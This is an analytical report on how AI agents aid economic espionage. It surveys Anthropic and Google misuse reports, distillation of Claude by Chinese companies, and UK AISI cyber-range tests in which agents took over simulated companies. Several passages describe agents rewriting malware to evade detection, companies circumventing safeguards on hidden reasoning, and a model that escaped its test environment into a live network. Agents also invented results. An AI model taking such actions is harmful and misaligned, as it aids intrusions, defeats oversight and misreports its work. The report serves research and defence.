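GTG-1002 was an extreme case. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 recorded actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques.

Most of this activity was preparation. Of the 832 users, 69 percent had the model help them develop tools, nearly always malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a network, which a spy usually has to do to reach the files worth stealing. Those 54 had the highest average risk scores.

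Guru and colleagues calculated each score, from 0 to 100, by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may account for some of the rise. The score is also Anthropic's own measure of how worrying the misuse looked, so an attack that failed or never took place can still score highly.

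Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques a user employed was no better a guide. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users employed more. The researchers conclude that the dangerous users are those who build a system that lets the model link many steps together on its own.

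Of the accounts that Anthropic banned, Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 with enough recorded detail to classify, which probably favours busy and careless users. Their figures also combine state spies with criminals, so they describe hackers in general. An intelligence service that used Claude only to translate and summarise stolen engineering documents might look like an ordinary customer and never lose its account.

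### GTG-20006 and the drone vision system

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them comes closer to economic espionage than anything else an AI company has described. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

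The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and think tanks in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That is ordinary espionage by a country at war. The group also sought drone technology. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete proprietary software development kit for a drone's vision system, the code engineers use to build products around the system. The operators then spent several days reverse-engineering the kit and recovered the product's design, a list of its hardware parts, its suppliers and details of another, unannounced product.

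A group with probable links to a state used AI to help it understand a stolen commercial product, and did so within days. The Stasi's evaluators typically took about four months to grade an item. But nobody knows how long these operators would have needed without AI, so the case doesn't show how much AI helped. A development kit is also about the easiest thing for a spy to understand, because its makers write it for outside engineers. Anthropic cannot observe what happens in Russian factories, and no public evidence shows whether anybody built a better drone as a result.

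Agents did much of the group's other work too. They researched targets, handled the deceptive messages that got the group into people's accounts, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. This threatens the kind of detection that exposed UNC6508's victims, which worked because UNC6508 reused its software. People still chose each target, but otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' standing instructions.

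This account is easier to check than the one of GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical indicators and named the malicious software. The group had also broken into at least three companies that run hotel guest wifi, to reach travellers such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Microsoft had published its own description of that method in July 2026. The link to Russian intelligence is still an inference from the targets, the methods and one operator's language.

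### GTG-10007, two students and mostly Chinese victims

The same report describes a group of Chinese speakers, GTG-10007, who probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of them were computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company, and another such company was considering the student for a job in offensive hacking.

The group used Claude to target about 50 organisations in fields from energy and healthcare to retail, along with government agencies in several regions. Its agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of these efforts turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and gathered public material, including American military documents and contract notices. Other software summarised and scored the material, then delivered it in the style of an intelligence report.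 APT1 did comparable work on a larger scale, and Mandiant thought that group needed at least dozens of operators.

The group is much weaker evidence about what states do. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that the public material the group's agents collected matches the Chinese state's priorities. But it also reports that the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions "exclusively" on victims inside China. That is hard to reconcile with another passage, in which the group obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but Anthropic mostly describes hackers stealing from companies in their own country. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. Chinese intelligence officers would have little reason to do either. The members could have been students building a reputation, or contractors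 who hoped to sell to the state and had other income in the meantime. Anthropic does not report that they took any trade secrets.

### Google's reports of 2026

Google has a wider view of hacking than Anthropic because it sees what people do with Gemini, defends the email accounts that hackers attack, and investigates break-ins through Mandiant. It can therefore sometimes connect a hacker's questions to Gemini with the attack that follows.

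The February edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini in late 2025, mostly as a research assistant. North Koreans who pose as recruiters used it to profile defence and cybersecurity companies, including particular jobs and their salaries. An Iranian group gave it a target's biography and asked it for a persona the target would reply to. Hackers whom Google has not linked to any state used Gemini to look up email accounts in Ukraine and the defence sector, and attacked all of those accounts shortly afterwards.

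Google concluded that none of these groups had gained a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. It found a tool advertised as able to run autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a campaign run mostly by agents. Both companies could be right, since each was describing what it had seen.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used agents against a Japanese technology company and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept a running record of the targets' systems and decided for themselves which tool to use next. By Google's account, they surveyed the targets and looked for weaknesses, which takes the case as far as the third step. Google does not report a theft. Other users asked AI models to map the hierarchy of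 particular departments in large companies, along with the companies' outside suppliers. An intelligence officer looking for an engineer to cultivate, as Xu Yanjun did at GE Aviation, would want a similar chart.

In September Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The main case in Google's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), is an attack in which no person took part at any stage, which Google believes is the first of its kind. The system watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they repaired and attacked organisations that had not yet installed them (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

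The victims appear to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education, so this was probably not economic espionage. Google named no group or state, and called the hackers Russian-speaking because of comments in their code, which anyone could have planted. Two other findings in the same report are more relevant, though Google reported no stolen designs in either case. It saw publicly available agent systems used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, and it found a China-linked group building an automated attack system, likely for espionage.

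Otto also reports that the fully automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. Those traces matter less to criminals than to spies who hope to stay in a network for a year, as the BRICKSTORM group does. After the makers of the PHP programming language repaired two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may be part of the reason for the increase, but the count does not show who found each flaw or how.

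### How far the agents got

The table compares the three groups that Anthropic described, and the one Google saw attacking the Japanese company, across the six steps of economic espionage.

| Step | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | Google's China-linked group, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to steal | People | People | People, with agents adding targets | Unknown, probably people |
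| Researching targets | Agents, almost alone | Agents | Agents, around the clock | Agents |
| Gaining access | Agents, once a person approved | Agents, under direction | People and agents | Agents looked for weaknesses |
| Finding and copying | Agents, with a person approving what to take | Agents, partly on a schedule | People and agents | No theft reported |
| Sorting and understanding | Agents graded the haul | AI helped to work out a product's design | Agents summarised public material | No theft reported |
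| Putting to use | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | No theft reported |

Anthropic says that people have kept the decisions that matter most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing the results. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step. The last row is empty partly because someone who builds a drone from a stolen design does most of the work in a workshop, where no AI company can see it. In distillation, by contrast, the copied knowledge goes straight into another computer program.

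### Distillation

Google points out that thieves used to have to break into a company to take its technology, but any customer of an AI model can try to copy it by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copier's engineers train models for a living, so they can use what they collect fairly easily, whereas East Germany's chipmakers failed at that stage.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. The online journal Just Security reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

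| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek nearly 900,000. The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges of the service's customers.

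According to Anthropic, Alibaba used what it harvested to help train three versions of its Qwen models. It mainly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Anthropic says its experiments show that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how good their models would have been without distillation. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true, but it doesn't tell us how much of the gains came from engineering.

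The US government has backed the companies' claims. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also wrote that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

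On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun, and lists the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

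The best-reported reply has come from the Chinese state rather than the companies. China's embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, a denial that doesn't address the specifics. But Anthropic's figures are hard for outsiders to test, because they depend on its judgement about which accounts belonged to whom.

### Is distillation theft, and does the state direct it?

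Whether distillation is theft of a trade secret depends on what the copier takes and how. A model's ordinary answers are weak candidates for trade secrets, since any customer can buy them and reverse engineering is lawful. Distillation is also common. Google calls unauthorised copying "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft", but it sells customers tools for distilling models. In 2025 it detected attempts to distil Gemini by private companies and researchers around the world. A Chinese company might add that American AI developers trained their models on other people's writing without asking and now face lawsuits over it.

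The hidden reasoning is a much stronger candidate for a trade secret than the answers are. Anthropic shows users only a summary of it to keep it secret, and describes how several of the companies got around that measure. Anthropic does not allow these companies to use its models, and it says the networks that supplied their access used false identities, stolen card details and stolen login credentials. Under the U.S. Code, misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a court might well decide that the exception for reverse engineering does not cover this conduct. Until a court rules, theft remains an accusation, though there is a good argument for it in the case of the reasoning and a poor one in the case of the answers.

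Even if the extraction was theft, it would be economic espionage only if it was meant to benefit the Chinese state. The companies that Anthropic and the agencies accuse are commercial firms that compete with one another. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. They did not claim that Beijing directs the companies, and a government can know about and welcome what its companies do without ordering it.

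Some of Anthropic's findings make it unlikely that the Chinese state closely directed this campaign. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer working for a large state-owned enterprise exposed the live passwords of several major Chinese companies in the same way. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a police system. A state managing the campaign would probably not have let its companies send military and police material to an American competitor. The companies seem to have been in a hurry and to have told neither their customers nor the authorities.

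Distillation therefore resembles the cases that led Shedd to call for reforming the legal definition, in which favoured firms steal for their own profit. The state may gain just as much as if it had ordered the theft. Tom Uren, a security analyst, accepts that the copying is theft of proprietary capabilities but doubts that the US government's plans will frighten the Chinese companies (Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

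### What the companies cannot see

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only how people used Claude. A spy who used Gemini to research a company, Claude to break into its network and a third model to read the stolen files would look like a minor and perhaps harmless customer to each AI provider. Anthropic also describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity seemed to come from the keys' owners.

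The published cases can't show how common AI-assisted espionage is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report. It also found no hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards, so the hackers in these cases were using less capable models. The safeguards may have kept hackers off Fable and Mythos, or Anthropic may have failed to detect them there.

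Both companies have commercial reasons to publish. In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic also argues that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence. Google's trackers describe its own AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. Each company accuses its competitors of distillation. Still, a company gains little from telling customers that foreign spies used its product to steal, and Anthropic volunteered that its agents had invented results. Anthropic's descriptions of what happened on its own servers are probably reliable, but its claims about who was responsible and what would have happened without AI deserve more doubt.

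The largest gap in this evidence is in open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because no AI company has a record of how they are used. The best of these models are only months behind the leading commercial ones. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps them catch up but does not carry over the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing GLM 5.3. Anthropic also found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when few of the exchanges concern them. Zhipu has released earlier GLM models for anyone to download.

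Other investigators can sometimes find activity that AI companies cannot see on their own platforms. The hackers in Google's November case combined commercial models with others on their own machines, and Google learned about them from their code and from victims' data on one of their servers. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack by autonomous AI on 13 August 2026, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks had separately found a Chinese-speaking individual using the same agent software, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Such discoveries depend on hackers leaving a server exposed or victims noticing an intruder. If UNC6508 is running AI models on its victims' cloud systems, as Google suspects, the victims may be the only ones who could notice.

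## Controlled tests of AI agents

Researchers can also study AI agents by building their own company network and having an agent attack it, so they don't have to wait for real espionage to be detected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most detailed results. Its evaluations go back to November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

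### Breaking into simulated companies

AISI calls its simulated networks ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. To take it over, an agent has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Researchers count how many steps the agent gets through before it reaches a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for a model's work. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a run that used the whole allowance cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

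The range favors the attacker. The agent starts with access to the network, AISI has put in the flaws it needs, and setting off an alarm has no consequences because nobody is defending the network.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. It averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of the model achieved twice as many complete attacks and was the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a big jump in ability does not always require a new release.

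AISI then built a much harder test, the Zero Energy range. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it is unusually relevant to economic espionage. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network separates research systems from corporate ones and runs automated security software. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The agent started without login details and had to gain administrator control over the research systems.

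| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

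AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range used to test AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

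The samples are small, so the exact success rates are somewhat uncertain. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 percent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of it succeeding twelve times in a row. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 counts only runs that finished. Even with lower success rates, the network would be vulnerable, because an attacker needs to get in only once.

The set-up also helped the models in several ways, according to AISI. A configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. One of Windows' own protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no staff using it. AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the tests, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, so a paying customer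 would not have got the same help.

Other limits of the tests could make the results understate what the models can do. AISI notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could all have improved the agents' performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the figures cover only what an agent can do alone.

The agents in Zero Energy also never had to steal any research, which would have required working out what was valuable and getting it out unnoticed. They won by taking control of the research systems, which completes the third step of economic espionage and makes the fourth possible.

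Outside testers found a similar but less complete jump between models. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, tested whether the models could find new flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any top-tier challenge. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so what people find difficult is evidently only a rough guide to which challenges a model will fail.

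### What happens when somebody is watching

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a human or AI team responding to the attack. Whether that matters in a real company depends on how alert the company is, and alertness varies between organisations. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency got initial access to a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated and shut down the attempt, but the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

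A team like the water facility's might well have stopped the Astra models, since an agent that tries many things in 15 hours gives defenders many chances to notice it. A slower team would not have stopped them in time. In Mandiant's cases from 2025, victims who found an intruder themselves took a median of 9 days, long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to finish its median run 14 times. AISI said after its spring tests that it planned to add active defences to its ranges. Until it publishes results with those defences, its figures are best read as the success rate against a company that does not respond.

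### What a 27-hour task is

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a piece of work an agent can handle. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. In simplified form:

*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

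Here *t* is the time a skilled person takes, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *t ÷ h* is 1 and the agent's chance of success is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these figures describe the difficulty of the work, and that agents usually finish several times faster than a person.

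AISI applies the same idea to hacking tasks, but requires success 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer use these tasks to find the model's limit.

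The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that holds for the newest estimate, 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

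In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a commentator on technology, compares projections from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap comes from using projections rather than METR's own measurements. The rest is probably real, because METR says its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary jobs.

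### Why software tasks are a poor stand-in for espionage

METR's human testers started each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. Critics often discount the results for this reason, since an experienced employee would be much faster. But a newcomer is about the right comparison for espionage, because a hacker who has just entered a company's network also doesn't know its habits, its abbreviations or where people keep things.

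The tests differ from spying in other ways that matter more. An agent writing a program can check it against tests and try again if it fails. A spy who guesses wrong may alert the victim, and may not find out for months whether a file was worth taking. Much of the time espionage takes is also spent waiting. UNC6508 stayed in the medical institution's network for 26 months, but spent much of that time waiting for email on chosen subjects, which would not have arrived any sooner for an agent with a longer horizon.

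METR has started to test tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to steal is more like these tasks than like programming, and in the operations Anthropic described, people mostly made that choice themselves.

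### Reading and rebuilding technical material

Time horizons are almost irrelevant to sorting a large haul of documents. METR explains that searching 10 million words for a few relevant items doesn't count as a long task, because many copies of a model can each take a small part. A state can divide a stolen archive the same way. If a model can judge one email correctly, the state can have it judge a million, limited by money and the model's error rate. The Stasi would have had to hire more evaluators to divide its reading this way.

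Some tests bear on the long task of understanding a single difficult item. AISI's short tasks include reverse engineering, which a spy needs after stealing a finished program without its source code. AISI's doubling times are therefore indirect evidence that agents are getting better at part of the fifth step, at least for software.

OpenAI's PaperBench, published in April 2025, came closer to testing the sixth step. Agents had to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the authors' code, and the best one earned 21 percent of the marks. On a smaller set of the papers, doctoral researchers reached about 41 percent after 48 hours of work. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The test's design is still useful because it measures whether an agent with a description of a method can make the method work, which East Germany's chip engineers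 struggled to do. The test covers machine learning, a field in which the whole product runs on computers.

Physical products are harder to test. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a round-up of findings from an American research group, models' scores on reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. The test used 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture. Reading a stolen engineering drawing similarly requires connecting pictures to objects, but assembling furniture involves almost none of the difficulties of making a turbine blade.

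None of the tests described here measured whether an agent could find the few valuable files in a mixed set of real company files in another language and explain them well enough for engineers to use. Such a test would be expensive but not dangerous, and a company could run it on its own archive.

### Messages that people act on

In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups to test phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click on something or reveal information. Twelve percent of those who received ordinary mass phishing emails clicked on the link, compared with 54 percent of those who received messages tailored to them by human experts. The share was also 54 percent for messages that an AI system had researched and written on its own. Having a person check and adjust the AI's work raised it only to 56 percent.

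With about 25 people in each group, each percentage could easily be off by 20 points. The trial shows that tailoring helped, but not whether AI was slightly better or worse than the experts. The AI reduced the labour needed. Most phishing emails are generic because an expert has to read about each target before writing a tailored email, and the AI did that reading too.

Heiding and Simon Lermen ran another trial in 2025 with 108 older volunteers, and 11 percent fell for at least one AI-written email. This is much lower than the 54 percent in the earlier trial, but the two studies used different people and messages, so the difference does not mean that the emails got worse. The results suggest that the rate depends heavily on who receives the message and what it claims to be. Neither trial tested employees of a company that trains its staff and filters its email.

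Clicking a link in an email is also a much smaller step than betraying secrets. Larger experiments on persuasion have mostly dealt with political opinions. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims and also tended to be less accurate. Adapting the argument to the individual made little difference, whereas in Heiding's first trial tailored emails did far better than generic ones. The results are compatible, since mentioning someone's own project helps an email look genuine, and a political argument does not have to look genuine to persuade.

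The trials support the claim that AI can produce a convincing first approach to very many people. But briefly changing someone's mind about a policy is poor evidence that a model could persuade an engineer to hand over her employer's designs.

### How soon others have the same ability

AISI disabled the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra models, which most spies cannot do. The capabilities of open-weight models are more relevant to an intelligence service that does not want a company monitoring what it does.

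On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from small, separate tasks and the seven-month figure from AISI's cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, one of those ranges, the earlier GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long operation.

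Newer tests suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models has held while both have become more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's open-weight model equalled a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, so anyone could download a model with that level of skill about five months after the closed model appeared. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

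If the gap stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra around May or June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a short record, and a developer could decide not to publish its strongest model. A government may not have to wait for publication. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the Chinese state could ask them for early access.

Price is already less of a barrier. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models. The cheapest model also got less far, but an intelligence service that can afford to try a thousand companies may accept a lower success rate.

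### Where the tests match the field reports

The tests and the reports from real operations are most alike on the early steps. In both, agents research targets, look for weaknesses and move from one system to another. Both also show agents attacking flaws after a repair is public but before it is in place. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A few days later, Google described a real system that attacked organisations slow to install repairs, with no person involved. Hackers were using this ability within weeks of the laboratory result, and may well have used it earlier.

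GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. This comparison exaggerates the protection that real defences gave, because GTG-1002 used a model more than a year older and Anthropic interrupted it. Still, some of the difference must arise because real networks have owners who respond and layouts that nobody designed as a test. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare GTG-1002 with AISI's spring results and call those results a "harbinger", but note that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has since partly addressed that limitation, but it had nobody responding either.

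No public report describes an agent breaking into a well-protected company and taking its trade secrets without a person approving the key steps. The closest case may be an accident described in the consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), in which a model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and entered another organisation's live network.

The lack of a known case of spying with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra is weak reassurance, because Astra went on sale only in November 2026. If a spy had used it in its first week and stayed hidden for 122 days, Mandiant's median, the victim would learn of it in March 2027. OpenAI's safeguards might have prevented such spying, and Anthropic says it found no hacking with its own strongest models. The simplest explanation for the lack of known cases is that very few people outside the AI companies have yet had access to such a model without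 its restrictions.

The tests above also leave out some things that real intruders have done. GTG-20006 used AI to recover a drone product's design from a stolen development kit within days. The BRICKSTORM and UNC6508 intruders stayed hidden for months inside working companies, whereas AISI's longest published median run lasted less than two days.

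## Which steps AI agents speed up

AI agents now do much of the work in some of the six steps of economic espionage and very little in others. A state needs all six, so the steps agents don't speed up matter as much as those they do. The evidence so far suggests that agents increase the number of thefts more than the number of finished products. This conclusion depends on what limits each step and how good the evidence of a speed-up is.

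### What limits each step

In the table, a field report describes a real operation, a test is a controlled experiment, and "argument only" means nobody has published evidence of either kind.

| Step | What limits it today | Evidence of speed-up | Strength of that evidence | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to steal | Officials' judgement about what the country lacks and could use | Almost none. One group's agents added organisations to its target list, which is a smaller decision | Argument only | Nearly all of it |
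| Researching targets | Hours of reading about each organisation and employee | Agents did this in the operations that Anthropic and Google described. Emails that AI researched and wrote drew as many clicks as experts' emails | Field reports and tests | Deciding whom to approach, and meeting them |
| Gaining access | Skilled hackers' time for intrusions, and trust for insiders | GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated company in a median of 15.4 hours. Agents also broke into real organisations | Tests and field reports, for intrusions only | Approving targets and break-ins, and winning over insiders |
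| Finding and copying | Learning an unfamiliar network without attracting attention | Agents spent hours searching and sorting databases while a person spent minutes | Field reports | Deciding what to take |
| Sorting and understanding | Too few linguists, analysts and engineers to read everything | A Russian-linked group used AI to work out a drone vision system's design in several days | One detailed field report | Checking for mistaken or invented results |
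| Putting to use | Engineers' experience, factories, suppliers and testing | None for physical products. Chinese AI companies trained models on Claude's answers | Argument only, apart from company reports on distillation | Building, testing and manufacturing |
| Sabotage | Knowledge of the particular site, and fear of retaliation | Claroty's AI repeated six months of research in 28 minutes. American agencies found AI-written code in apparent preparations | One test and one official warning | Choosing the effect and the moment |

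Hardly any of this evidence compares the same work with and without AI, and Claroty's comparison overstated the AI's advantage. Any single figure for how much AI speeds up a step, such as "ten times", is therefore a guess.

Most of the tests also measure isolated skills instead of a complete attack, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AISI's simulated companies are an exception, because they test the steps of an attack together, up to the point of theft. The report adds that a model's success at finding flaws in source code does not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see.

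The evidence is growing fastest for gaining access and for finding and copying data. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one criminal used a team of agents to build and launch, in less than six hours, a large operation to steal login details. Anthropic describes another group of criminals that collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, use of the model to build attack tools fell by 12 percent between the first and second halves of the year. Its use to look for accounts inside a victim's network rose by about 9 percent, and its use to copy data out automatically rose by about 6 percent. These changes are small, but they suggest that hackers are starting to trust AI with work inside the network as well as with preparation.

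### Why the slowest step sets the limit

Suppose that each step takes a certain number of staff-days, *s*, and that AI makes it *k* times faster. The labour for the whole project is then:

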